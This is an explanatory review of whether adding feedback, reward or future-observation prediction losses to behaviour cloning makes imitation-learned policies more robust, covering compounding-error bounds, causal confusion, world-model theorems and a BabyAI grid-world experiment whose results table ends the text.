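# Adding feedback and consequence prediction to imitation learning: does it make policies more robust?

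## What an added prediction loss is, and what robustness means for a cloned policy

Imitation learning trains an agent from recordings of an expert doing a task. The agent may be a robot arm, a character in a game or a language model that clicks through web pages. Training produces a policy, which is a function, now usually a neural network, that maps what the agent observes to its next action. Behaviour cloning is the simplest and most widely used form of imitation learning. It uses ordinary supervised learning to train the network to predict the expert's action from what the expert saw. It doesn't use rewards, and the network never acts during training.

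Cloned policies are often brittle. They do well in situations that closely match the recordings but badly in ones that differ slightly. Some researchers try to fix this by training the network to predict both the expert's action and what comes after it, which may be a reward, a comment in words or the agent's next observation. They hope the network will learn a world model, which predicts how the environment changes when the agent acts, and that this model will help the policy cope better when something goes wrong.

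### How cloning errors compound

Take N recorded pairs of a situation s_i and an expert action a_i, and write π_θ(a | s) for the probability that a network with weights θ assigns to action a in situation s. The cloning loss, in the form that Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, use for language-model agents, is

L_action = −Σ log π_θ(a_i | s_i)

A pair adds about 0.1 to the loss if the network gives the expert's action a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if the probability is 0.1. Robot arms take continuous commands rather than choices from a fixed set of actions, so designers usually replace the log-probability with a regression error or with flow matching, a loss that trains the network to turn random noise into a plausible command.

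Every s_i in that sum is a situation the expert reached. In use, the policy reaches situations through its own actions, and one slip can put it somewhere the expert never went, where nothing in training pinned down its behaviour. It then errs more often, which takes it further off. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived a bound on the damage that grows with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate it as

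J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

Here J is the expected total cost of an episode of T steps, where each step's cost is between 0 and 1; π* is the expert; and ε is the probability that the clone picks a wrong action in a situation drawn from the expert's own episodes. The bound grows with T² because the chance of at least one mistake in T steps is at most Tε, and a mistake can add at most T to the cost, so the expected added cost is at most T²ε. If a clone errs once in a thousand steps on a 100-step task, one would expect 0.1 bad steps per episode if mistakes did not spread, but the bound allows 10. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises the bound to 40.

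*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) describes the squared term as the "inability to get back on track once the learner makes a mistake". Ross, Gordon and Bagnell consider the case where recovery is possible. If a single wrong action adds at most u to the total task loss when the expert takes over afterward, the learner's extra loss falls to at most uTε, provided that ε now measures errors in the states the learner itself visits. Their algorithm, DAgger, runs the learner, has the expert label the states the learner visits, and retrains on the enlarged dataset, so the expert must remain available during training.

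The quadratic bound is tight, meaning cloning does this badly on some problems, but it describes a worst case. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that with the logarithmic loss above, the clone's shortfall can grow only linearly in T if the expert is deterministic and a single network, used at every time step, can represent it. In the paper's experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, the shortfall, on a reward scale adjusted for episode length, did not grow as episodes got longer.

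Errors can grow much faster in continuous control. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that they can grow exponentially with the horizon even when the physical system is stable. Robot policies commonly output a chunk of k actions at a time. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) shows that, if the policy fits the expert across the whole chunk, this lowers the worst-case growth over T steps from the order of 2^T to the order of (k+1)^(T/k). For 20 steps and chunks of five, the factor falls from 1,048,576 to 1,296, which is still large.

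Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, injected small action errors at individual states across twelve manipulation tasks and measured whether they grew or shrank. States where the error could be confidently shown to shrink were rare. Among states where the rate of growth or shrinkage could be resolved, growth was common, and letting the policy take a new observation and replan seldom turned it into confidently measured shrinkage. Because the growth tended to come early, a short measurement window can badly overstate growth over a longer run.

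The coverage of the training data also affects whether errors compound. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* reports that expert data with good coverage prevent compounding even in unstable systems. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) gives an error bound that does not grow with T when demonstrations include exploratory noise. An added prediction loss does not require changing the demonstrations, but gives the network more to learn from each one.

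### One backbone, two losses

The combined objective is a weighted sum:

L = L_action + λ·L_aux

L_aux is the auxiliary loss, which trains an extra output that the policy does not need in order to act. The loss weight λ sets how much L_aux counts, and λ = 0 gives plain cloning.

*FutureNav* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) trains a navigation policy, a vision-language model that follows written directions through indoor scenes using four actions: stop, move forward, turn left and turn right. Each training example contains the directions, the camera frames so far, the expert's action (say, forward) and the frame recorded after it. The backbone, a large stack of layers shared by the action and prediction tasks, turns the directions and the frames so far into internal features called the policy representation. The action head turns these features into probabilities for the four actions. If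 it gives "forward" a probability of 0.7, the action loss is −ln 0.7, or about 0.36.

A prediction head does its work on the same features. It takes those for the current frame, together with those for the expert's action, and outputs 2,048 numbers: an estimate of how a frozen image encoder will describe the next frame. The encoder has meanwhile processed the real next frame, and the squared distance between the two descriptions is the auxiliary loss. Because the encoder is frozen, training cannot lower this loss by making the target easier. Say the distance comes to 1.5. With FutureNav's weight of 0.1, the total is 0.36 + 0.15 = 0.51. (The full system adds two more prediction heads, each also weighted 0.1.)

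The optimiser then computes, for every trainable weight, the direction of change that lowers the total. Weights that belong to one head alone get a gradient from one loss alone. In the shared backbone the two gradients add up:

g = ∇L_action + λ·∇L_aux

Where the gradients of the two losses agree, the backbone moves further in the common direction. Where they conflict, improving prediction makes imitation worse, or the reverse. *Loss is its own Reward* (Shelhamer, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 2016) already raised this risk of interference for reinforcement learning. The size of λ means little when compared across papers, because a squared distance over 2,048 numbers, for instance, has a different scale from a cosine distance.

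Designers usually discard the prediction head after training. By default, FutureNav runs only its action branch, so the extra losses add no computation when it runs. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) takes the same approach for robot policies and never generates a future image, even in training. Any remaining benefit must then be in the backbone's weights, either as an implicit world model or as better features for choosing actions, and we can't tell which from the success rate alone.

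Some policies with a future-prediction loss also differ from the plain policy at run time. *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares four designs for vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are robot policies built on a pretrained vision-language model. In the lightest design, a small predictor reads the backbone's visual features during training and is then removed, so the deployed policy has the same structure as the plain one. The other three keep added components that feed the action head at run time, such as a second transformer stream that models the future. A gain from one of those three may come from the extra computation at run time as well as from the training loss.

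The two losses can also be applied in sequence. In *Early Experience*, Zhang and colleagues first train a language model to predict what the environment returns, then fine-tune the same weights on expert actions. The model outputs both predictions and actions as text, so there is no separate prediction head to remove.

### What the network can be made to predict

Prediction targets differ in how much the backbone must encode to predict them accurately. A scalar reward requires the least. The backbone needs features that distinguish actions that advance the task from those that don't, but it doesn't need to encode how the scene will look afterwards. In many tasks the reward is zero at nearly every step, so a head that always outputs zero achieves a low loss without learning which actions advance the task.

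Verbal feedback can give a reason as well as a judgement. For example, the comment that a door is closed links a failed move to a particular object, and a network must represent both the door and its state to predict that comment. *FOSSIL* (McCallum, Parekh and Suglia, 2025) uses such comments as a prediction target in a grid world, encoded as sentence embeddings, which are vectors that summarise a sentence's meaning. Feedback prediction covers both rewards and comments.

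Observation prediction trains the network to predict the next observation. Pixels are the most demanding format because the network must get textures and shadows right as well as the cup the robot is about to knock over, and the textures may account for most of the error. For a language-model agent, the next observation is text, such as a tool's reply, a web page, or an error message after an invalid date. Standard next-token prediction can handle this text, though ordinary fine-tuning often excludes it from the loss (loss masking). The model has to encode the site's rules about dates to predict the error message, but it can predict the page's menu just by copying.

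Many recent robot policies predict the features that a pretrained encoder extracts from the future frame. The encoder determines what the network must capture, because the loss doesn't penalize the policy for ignoring details that the encoder discards. Ma and colleagues test encoders that preserve pixel detail, others that capture the identity of objects, one for three-dimensional geometry and one for motion in video.

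Whether the head gets the action as an input also matters. FutureNav's forward-dynamics head does, so it can learn that turning left leads to a different view than moving forward. Another FutureNav head predicts the next view without the action, and can do well by learning what usually comes next in an expert's walk through a building. Both count as future prediction in the literature, but only the first explicitly models what a chosen action does.

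In inverse dynamics, the network instead predicts which action led from one observation to the next. To do this, it needs to encode changes the agent causes, but it doesn't need to encode unrelated ones, such as a lamp flickering in the background. Shelhamer and colleagues point out that this is often easier than predicting the next observation, because there are usually far fewer possible actions than possible observations. FutureNav's inverse head, for example, picks one of four actions.

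### Origins in reinforcement learning

Auxiliary losses like this became prominent in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016) built an agent called UNREAL that added three weighted losses to a standard learner. One, reward prediction, trained the agent to classify the next reward as positive, negative or zero from three recent frames. Because non-zero rewards were rare, they sampled training sequences so that half ended in one. The predictor served only to shape the agent's features. Another loss trained the network to control its input by learning which actions would most change the pixels in each patch of the screen.

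On 13 three-dimensional game levels, UNREAL averaged 87% of expert human performance, compared with 54% for the base agent, and learned about ten times faster. On the three levels where Jaderberg and colleagues compared auxiliary targets, learning to control pixel changes worked better than predicting them, and predicting them worked better than reconstructing the input image. Reconstruction sped up early learning but led to lower final scores than using no auxiliary loss. Jaderberg and colleagues suspected that it focused the network on irrelevant scenery. They also reported that UNREAL was more "robust", meaning that it tolerated a wider range of learning rates and similar training settings. This is a property of the training procedure, not a measure of how well a finished agent copes with a disturbance.

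Shelhamer and colleagues tried a wider range of losses in the same year, including reward, dynamics, inverse dynamics and reconstruction, as pre-training for six Atari games. Combining the first three gave final scores between 99% and 111% of the baseline's. Scores with dynamics alone varied widely, with 105% on Qbert and 37% on Breakout, for example.

Both papers were motivated by the scarcity of reward, which means that a reinforcement learner learns little from most of its experience. Behaviour cloning does not have this problem, because the expert's action labels every step. The case for an auxiliary loss in cloning therefore depends on what the policy learns from the extra target, and the speed-ups reported in 2016 may not carry over.

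### Four kinds of robustness

Researchers use "robust" for cloned policies in at least four senses, and a policy can have one of these properties without the others.

A policy is robust to perturbed inputs if it still completes a task when the scene looks different or the instruction is worded differently. The benchmark LIBERO-Plus tests this in simulated manipulation tasks by varying the camera, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, lighting, background, sensor noise and object layout. Even within this category, success rates can vary widely with the type of change. Ma and colleagues' baseline, trained on actions alone, completes 96.7% of the unperturbed tasks, 96.0% under changed lighting and 48.2% under a changed camera.

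When actions are perturbed, the environment carries out a different action from the one the policy picked, as when a gripper slips or a motor fails. This is the most direct test of compounding error, because the experimenter deliberately pushes the agent off the expert's path and checks whether it recovers. Training on images with altered colours might make a policy much more robust to changes in lighting without helping it recover from perturbed actions.

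Missing or false feedback affects a policy only if the policy takes feedback as input while it runs. Such a policy's performance may collapse if the comments stop or are replaced with nonsense. A policy that used feedback only as a training target is unaffected.

New task combinations test an agent without any disturbance. For example, an agent that has learned to fetch red balls and blue keys is asked to fetch a blue ball. Many authors call this compositional generalisation and treat it separately from robustness, while others group it with perturbed inputs under "out-of-distribution" performance. McCallum and colleagues test it separately from replaced actions and from missing or false feedback, so one can see where an added loss helps.

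### Why retention can mislead

Nominal success is the share of tasks a policy completes under undisturbed test conditions. To measure robustness, researchers often report retention, which is success under a perturbation divided by nominal success. Retention is useful for comparing policies of different strength, but it can be misleading. A policy that falls from 80% to 60% retains 75% of its nominal success, while one that falls from 40% to 32% retains 80%. The weaker policy looks more robust by both retention and the drop in percentage points (8 against 20), even though it completes fewer tasks under the perturbation (32% against 60%).

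Retention, the ratio of perturbed to nominal success, can also make an auxiliary loss look better than it is. Suppose that adding the loss lowers nominal success from 80% to 70% and leaves success under perturbation at 60%. Retention rises from 75% to 86%, although the policy is worse in nominal conditions and no better under perturbation. If the loss instead raises nominal success from 40% to 60% and perturbed success from 32% to 48%, retention stays at 80%. The new policy is much more useful under perturbation, but only because it is better at the task in general, not because it is less sensitive to the perturbation.

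Retention is also noisier than it looks, because chance affects both the numerator and the denominator. With 50 independent trials per condition, the standard error is about 10 percentage points for the stronger policy's 75% retention and about 21 for the weaker policy's 80%, so the weaker policy's apparent advantage could easily be due to chance. A comparison of cloned policies with and without an added loss needs to report both nominal and perturbed success rates, with the number of trials for each.

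## Why predicting consequences might make a policy more robust, and why it might not

Behaviour cloning trains a network only to predict the expert's action in the recorded situations, so its internal features can leave out anything about the scene that doesn't help with that. If the expert gives a ball and a wooden block the same gentle push, the network can treat the two objects alike. A network that also has to predict the next camera frame must tell them apart, because the ball keeps rolling and the block stops. Knowing this difference could help a robot work out where the object went after a bad push.

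### What prediction guarantees in theory

Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, made a version of this argument precise for reinforcement learning. They call features sufficient if any two situations with the same features also have the same value for every action, so that an agent that sees only the features can still learn the best policy. One objective they studied trains the features to maximise

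I(Z_{t+1}; Z_t, A_t)

Here Z_t stands for the features at step t, A_t for the action, and I for mutual information, which measures how much knowing the current features and action reduces uncertainty about the next features. They proved that features maximising this quantity are sufficient for any reward that depends on the state. Such features capture everything predictable about what follows an action, including the later rewards, so they determine how good each action is.

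The guarantee fails if the objective leaves out the action. Rakelly and colleagues give a four-state example in which two states require opposite actions but lead to the same mix of next states when actions are random. A network can merge the two states without making its predictions worse, and the resulting policy gets a reward of 0.5, compared with 1.0 for the best policy. Inverse dynamics also fails, because the network can discard information about anything the agent doesn't control, such as the colour of a traffic light. Adding the immediate reward as a prediction target doesn't fix this. Therefore, only the forward-dynamics head among FutureNav's three prediction heads resembles the objective with the guarantee.

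The proof assumes that the network fits perfectly and that the data comes from a policy that reaches every state with nonzero probability. Expert demonstrations don't meet the second condition. If the expert never drops the cup, for example, the data contains no dropped cups. Sufficiency also concerns what a learner could do with the features, whereas an action head trained by cloning uses them only to copy the expert.

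Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, proves that with unlimited demonstrations and perfect training, predicting the future doesn't change the cloned policy at all. Yu compares a plain clone with a model that first predicts a future observation and then infers the action that goes with it. Suppose the expert turns left at some junction 70% of the time. The plain clone learns to turn left with probability 0.7. The other model predicts the view down the left corridor with probability 0.7, infers "left" from that view, and so also turns left 70% of the time. For any history h that occurs in the demonstrations,

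Σ_y p(y | h) · p(a | h, y) = p(a | h)

where y runs over the possible futures. The same conclusion holds for an auxiliary loss whose head the designer later discards. If the network is large enough to fit both targets, the extra term leaves the best achievable action predictions where they were.

This doesn't rule out gains in practice. Real networks train on limited data, and Yu accepts that predicting the future may help them learn better features. The equality also covers only histories that appear in the demonstrations. Two cloned policies can agree on all of those histories and still behave quite differently after a mistake takes them outside the demonstrations, so robustness depends on which of many equally good fits training produces.

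### Causal confusion

Some of those fits produce bad policies. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from camera images that include a dashboard indicator, which lights up whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the indicator is on. This matches the recordings almost perfectly, because a driver who is braking now was usually braking a moment ago. But when the network drives, it never starts braking, because the indicator only comes on once the car is already braking. A network that can't see the dashboard has to respond to pedestrians instead, and drives well. Causal confusion means mistaking something that accompanies the expert's action for its cause.

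To reproduce the effect, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the input in several standard control tasks. In Atari games it appeared as a small symbol on the screen. Policies that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well as policies that didn't, or failed completely. In Pong, the confused policy predicted held-out expert actions better but played worse. They also cite a driving experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, where a policy that saw the car's past path predicted the expert better than one that didn't (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better) but drove about half as far and had roughly twice as many collisions. Error on held-out demonstrations, the usual check on a cloned policy, therefore doesn't reveal the problem and can even be lower for the confused policy.

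Later papers describe other cases. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studies policies that repeat their own last action. *CIVIL* (2025) describes a coffee-making robot that saw the cup next to a bowl in every demonstration and may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that some earlier work blamed distribution shift driven by feedback rather than confusion about causes. It still calls all these failures "a standing hazard of imitation learning", because nobody has shown that any fix other than repeatedly querying the expert, as DAgger does, transfers from one instance to another.

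De Haan and colleagues argue that a policy must rely solely on the true causes of the expert's actions to be as robust as possible to distribution shift. They train one network with many random masks, each of which hides some of the n inputs, out of 2^n possible masks. They then choose the mask that works best, either by running the policy under different masks or by asking the expert about situations where the masks lead to different actions. Both methods need information that the original recordings don't contain.

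### A lamp and a door

A made-up example shows what a prediction loss can and can't do about this. An agent faces a door, and a lamp above the door is on exactly when the door is open. The expert walks forward when the door is open and waits when it is shut. The recording has 1,000 steps, 500 with the door open and 500 with it shut.

A clone that uses either the lamp or the door matches the expert on all 1,000 steps. A head that predicts whether the agent will move can also use either cue and be right every time. If the head receives the action as an input too, it needs neither cue, because in the recording the agent moves whenever it tries to walk and stays put whenever it waits. A million more steps from the same expert wouldn't help, because the lamp and the door would still have matching values at every step and the recording still wouldn't show anyone walking into a shut door.

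We then add 100 exploratory steps. The agent tries to walk forward on each one, and someone switches the lamp on and off at random. Each of the four combinations of lamp and door comes up 25 times, so the two cues disagree on 50 steps.

| | Reads the lamp | Reads the door |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in cloning, 1,000 expert steps | 0 | 0 |
| Errors in prediction, 1,000 expert steps | 0 | 0 |
| Errors in prediction, 100 exploratory steps | 50 | 0 |

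A head that reads the lamp can only partly reduce its loss by hedging. Across both datasets, walking succeeds 525 times out of 550 with the lamp on and 25 times out of 50 with it off. The head's best predicted probabilities of success are therefore 0.95 and 0.5, which give a total logarithmic loss of about 136 over the 1,100 steps. A head that reads the door can bring the loss to nearly zero, so training now pushes the backbone to encode the door.

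The head can learn whether the lamp or the door matters because the two sometimes disagree during exploration. Had the lamp stayed wired to the door, the head would have learned that something blocks the way when the lamp is off and the door is shut, but not which of the two matters. Yu proves a general result of this kind for a family of environments with two actions. Every method that learns only from watching does worse than the best policy in at least one of these environments, even with unlimited recordings. A single informative experiment, in which the learner sets the action itself, removes the shortfall.

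Even after the 100 extra steps, the action head may go on reading the lamp. The exploratory steps have no expert actions attached, so they don't enter the cloning loss, and on the 1,000 steps that do, the lamp is still as good as the door. Suppose the action head computes

score = w_lamp · lamp + w_door · door

with each cue equal to +1 or −1, and walks when the score is positive. On the expert's data the two cues are equal, so only the sum of the weights matters. Weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1) fit identically. With the lamp on and the door shut, the first pair walks into the door and the second waits.

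The weights that training finds depend on how prominent each feature is. If the backbone represents the lamp with numbers three times as large as the door's, gradient descent from zero gives the lamp three times the weight. The lamp then contributes nine times as much to the score as the door, so the policy follows the lamp. The auxiliary loss may well make the door feature large enough that the policy follows the door instead, and this is the most plausible way for it to make a policy more robust. But the combined objective doesn't require this, so a policy could still walk into the door even if its backbone clearly encodes the door's state.

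There are more reliable ways to make the policy use the door. If the expert labeled the exploratory steps, the cloning loss itself would rule out using the lamp. The agent could also keep its prediction head and choose actions by comparing the head's predictions for each one. Policies that discard the head after training can't make this comparison, which Yu treats as the real difference between imitating an expert and using a world model.

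### From robustness to a world model, and not back

Two theorems from Google DeepMind often come up in arguments for prediction losses. The first, from *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), concerns an agent that makes a single decision and receives a payoff. Someone changes the environment from outside, for example by shifting an object or giving a treatment to every patient on a ward, and tells the agent what changed. Suppose that for every such local change to any variable, and every random mixture of changes, the agent's expected payoff is within δ of the best possible. Then, for almost all tasks of this type, one can use the agent's decisions alone to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects the payoff. A causal model is a graph of which variables affect which, with a probability for each effect. The reconstruction error is zero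 when δ is zero and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small.

The proof works by gradually varying the mixture of changes and using the points where the agent's decision flips to work out the probabilities. The theorem also assumes that the best decision depends on how the environment behaves, and that the decision doesn't affect the payoff by changing the environment. The second assumption holds for a doctor estimating a patient's risk, but not for a robot moving a cup. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to cases like the robot's, but they don't prove it.

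Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, cover agents that act over many steps. Their environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent and all reachable from one another, and its rules don't change. The agent takes goals as input, and a goal can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals. If the agent's chance of reaching each goal is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, its policy determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with

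|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition that happens half the time and an agent with δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.11 for goals of depth 51 and 0.05 for depth 201. The method offers the agent a choice between two goals, for instance that a transition succeeds at most k times in n attempts, or that it succeeds more than k times. A competent agent picks the one it is more likely to achieve, so the value of k at which it switches goals indicates its estimate of the transition's probability.

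By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not encode anything about the transition probabilities, even if it is optimal. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) relaxes several of the conditions, allowing agents that choose at random, that do well only on average, and that see only part of the environment. Nayebi reaches a similar conclusion, but notes that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must make distinctions "that are never tested by the goals". For example, if the lamp and the door always change together in an agent's tasks, the agent does not need to tell them apart.

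In all of these results, the agent already performs well, and the conclusion is that its behaviour encodes a model. The argument for an auxiliary loss needs the converse, that training an agent to predict makes it perform well. Some papers move quickly from one claim to the other. For example, *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2025 theorem as a reason to align a cloned policy's features with the environment's dynamics, though simple one-step prediction gave limited generalisation in its experiments.

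Richens and Everitt also prove a result in the other direction, that a nearly correct causal model is enough to derive policies that do well under the same changes, with a shortfall proportional to the model's error. This requires an accurate model of every relevant variable, and someone has to compute the policy from it. A low prediction loss on expert data provides neither, as the lamp example shows. Richens and colleagues similarly note that their own theorem shows that a policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else.

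The theorems do support a weaker claim. A policy that copes with a wide enough range of changes or goals must encode a good deal about how its environment works, so a training method that never supplies this information can't produce such a policy. They don't show that the information has to come from a prediction loss, and cloning an expert across many varied tasks might supply it too.

### Distractors and conflicting objectives

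A network can also become good at predicting the wrong things. Nair, Savarese and Finn (2020) point out in *Goal-Aware Prediction* that reconstructing future states is a different goal from completing a task, and that the difference matters most when the scene is far more complex than the model can represent. Suppose the network has room to represent either a door handle that covers 9 pixels or a train passing the window that covers 400. If every pixel changes by the same amount, leaving out the train adds about 44 times as much squared error as leaving out the handle, so the network represents the train instead of the handle.

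In *When does Self-Prediction help?*, Voelcker, Kastner and colleagues (2024) mathematically analyzed linear networks with a fixed policy. The main task was to estimate future reward, and the auxiliary task was to predict either the full next observation or the network's own features for that observation, which they call latent self-prediction. A network with k features that learns only to predict observations keeps the k directions that best explain the next observation, whether or not they matter for reward. If the reward depends on directions outside those k, adding this loss to the main one prevents training from settling on the most accurate reward estimates. With latent self-prediction, a solution with no error remains possible, but they didn't prove that training finds it.

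Their experiments on five small Atari-style games, with 30 runs per condition, only partly agree. Agents trained with either loss never did worse than the plain learner and often did better, and latent self-prediction beat observation prediction in three of the five games. When they added random noise to the input as a distractor, self-prediction had a small advantage in some games. When the distractor was moving images from another game, which have a pattern a network can learn, neither loss had a clear advantage, and in several cases the agents failed to learn at all. *Learning Representations for Pixel-based Control* (2021) had reported that distractors can make reconstruction-based learning fail completely, and suggested reconstructing only the parts of the scene that matter for the task.

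A self-predicting network can reduce its loss to zero by giving every situation the same features, as Tang, Guo and colleagues (2023) note in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*. Designers can prevent this, for example by taking the target from a frozen encoder, but the network can still drop information that is needed to choose an action if that information is unpredictable. Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, built tiny images in which one corner patch determines the right action but flips unpredictably. Networks trained on four kinds of latent prediction, including one that received the action, dropped the patch. A simple classifier trying to read it from their features was right about 52% of the time or less, where guessing gives 50%. Making the features 64 times larger raised accuracy for the basic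 method only from 51% to 56%. Pixel reconstruction kept the patch, but also every irrelevant detail. Adding reward prediction kept only what mattered, and the classifier was already right 77% of the time with rewards on just 2% of the steps.

This is a serious problem for a network that trains on prediction alone, but probably a smaller one for cloning with an added loss. The agent in Pendharkar's main experiments acted at random. When its actions depended on the patch, as an expert's would, a network that learned to predict those actions could keep information about the patch. Work on latent action models, which try to infer actions from unlabelled video, supports this. *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (2026) shows that reconstructing future frames lets irrelevant changes in the scene leak into the inferred actions. In *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (2025),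 true action labels on 1% of the data were enough to overcome such noise in a linear model. The action labels in behaviour cloning preserve whatever the expert visibly reacts to, but not a feature like the door, whose effect on the expert looks the same as the lamp's.

The two losses can still conflict where they depend on the same weights. For a single weight w with an action loss of (w − 1)² and an auxiliary loss of (w + 1)², the action loss alone is lowest at w = 1. With a loss weight λ of 0.1 on the auxiliary loss, the combined minimum moves to w = 0.82, where the action loss is 0.03. With λ = 1, it moves to w = 0, where the action loss is 1. A larger backbone can reduce the conflict by storing the two solutions in different weights, but the auxiliary loss then helps the action head less because the two heads share fewer features. Researchers have begun to measure this conflict directly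 in language-model agents.

*Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent* (2024) tested whether predicting observations might help an agent understand its environment better or might leave it mediocre at two tasks. On the selected tasks, the added loss improved learning as long as its weight was well balanced, and the agent scored 99.1%. That balance may not carry over to other problems. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025), which adds latent self-prediction to a reinforcement learner, found it crucial in some environments and harmful in others, and advises practitioners to test it on their own task.

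## Predicting language feedback and rewards: a grid-world experiment

McCallum and colleagues tested feedback prediction in FOSSIL, using agents that follow written instructions in a grid world. They trained agents with and without an extra head that predicts the reward or comment following each action. They measured how often the agents completed unfamiliar missions and how robust they were when actions misfired or comments were missing. Prediction raised average success on unfamiliar missions by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points. It improved robustness more, but only for agents that read comments while acting.

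### The grid world and its demonstrations

The agent moves through rooms laid out as a grid of cells, some of which hold coloured balls, boxes or keys. It sees only the cells in front of it, and those behind it or behind walls are blacked out. It has six actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, and toggle, which opens doors and boxes. A typical mission is to pick up a green ball or to put a red key next to a blue box.

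The rooms come from BabyAI, a common testbed for agents that follow instructions. BabyAI generates missions at random, which makes it hard to keep a particular kind of mission out of the training data. McCallum and colleagues built a modified version, BabyAI-XGen, in which the experimenter controls how missions are generated. For example, the training set can include yellow keys and blue balls but no yellow balls, and every test mission can have a yellow ball as its target.

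The expert is a planning program that searches for a short route to the goal. For each training task, McCallum and colleagues made one dataset of about 12,000 planner episodes and another of about 4,000 planner episodes and 8,000 suboptimal ones. Every recorded episode ends in success, including the suboptimal ones. To make the suboptimal episodes, they replaced each planner action with a random one with probability 0.5 or 0.75, then let the planner continue from wherever the agent ended up. Since a random choice among the six actions matches the planner's one time in six, roughly 40% of steps at the lower setting and 60% at the higher one differ from what the planner chose.

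These detours show the network what happens after a mistake, which expert data alone can't do. But the action loss trains the network to reproduce every recorded action, including the random ones, so a network that fits the mixed data perfectly will often act at random. It needs some way to distinguish the planner's actions from the random ones.

Feedback can provide this. After each action, a set of rules checks the simulator's internal state and fills in a sentence template if something notable has happened. The agent gets praise for completing a subgoal, criticism for handling the wrong object, and an explanation when an action has no effect. For example, an agent that walks into a wall receives the message "Not a good idea! You can't move forward while you're facing the wall." The rules for these explanations come from an earlier paper, *Is Feedback All You Need?* (McCallum, Taylor-Davies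 and colleagues, 2023).

The same events determine the rewards. The agent receives 1 for completing the mission, 1 divided by the number of subgoals for completing one of its subgoals, and −0.01 for a failed action. All other steps give a reward of 0.

### What the policy reads and what it predicts

The policy is a small Transformer trained from scratch. Its input is the instruction, followed by the images and actions so far. The scalar version also receives the return-to-go, the total reward still to come in the episode. During training this number comes from the recording, and at test time the experimenter sets a target return of 1. The language version instead receives the comments, each compressed into a vector by a frozen sentence encoder. The combined version receives both the return-to-go and the comments, while a baseline receives only the instruction, images and actions.

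Prediction is optional in the three versions with feedback. The heads use these losses:

L_language = MSE(P_f(h_t), f_{t+1})

L_reward = MSE(P_r(h_t), r_{t+1})

Here h_t is the backbone's hidden state at step t, f_{t+1} is the vector for the next comment, r_{t+1} is the next reward, P_f and P_r are the two heads, and MSE is the mean squared error. The heads get no separate input for the action, so they have information about it only to the extent that h_t encodes it. Their predictions are used only to compute the loss, not as input to the policy.

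The reward head gets little training signal from failed actions. It ends in a sigmoid, which only outputs numbers between 0 and 1, so it can't produce the penalty of −0.01. Predicting zero instead gives a squared error of just 0.0001, compared with 0.25 for missing a subgoal worth 0.5. The comment on a failed action is a full sentence with its own vector, so the language head gets a much stronger training signal from failed actions.

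McCallum and colleagues combined the losses in a weighted average and let gradient descent adjust the weights along with the rest of the network, rather than setting the loss weight λ by hand. Gradient descent can then lower the average by shifting weight to the smaller loss, without improving either prediction. For example, if the action loss is 0.5 and the feedback loss is 0.1, the average is 0.30 with equal weights but 0.14 with 90% of the weight on the feedback loss. Methods that learn their weights usually include a penalty to prevent this. The paper doesn't describe one or report the final weights, so we can't tell how strongly the feedback loss shaped the backbone. Training stopped when the action loss on held-out demonstrations stopped falling, regardless of the feedback loss.

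### Success on unfamiliar missions

Six tests put the agents in situations that were not in the training data. Four change the instruction and two change the rooms. Each cell in the table gives the success rate in per cent, first without feedback prediction and then with it. All of these agents trained on the mixed data.

| What is new in the test | Scalar | Language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape together (yellow balls) | 69.6 → 69.4 | 68.0 → 69.7 | 70.3 → 71.7 |
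| Colour (any yellow object) | 68.0 → 68.8 | 66.5 → 69.1 | 66.6 → 68.6 |
| Location (objects to the left) | 19.7 → 21.3 | 13.8 → 14.6 | 17.7 → 20.3 |
| More complex instruction sequences | 69.8 → 71.9 | 59.1 → 66.1 | 67.3 → 69.5 |
| More complex room layouts | 80.6 → 80.0 | 80.9 → 79.2 | 78.0 → 78.5 |
| More obstacles | 87.3 → 85.6 | 88.3 → 85.9 | 83.9 → 81.6 |
| Average | 65.8 → 66.2 | 62.8 → 64.1 | 64.0 → 65.0 |

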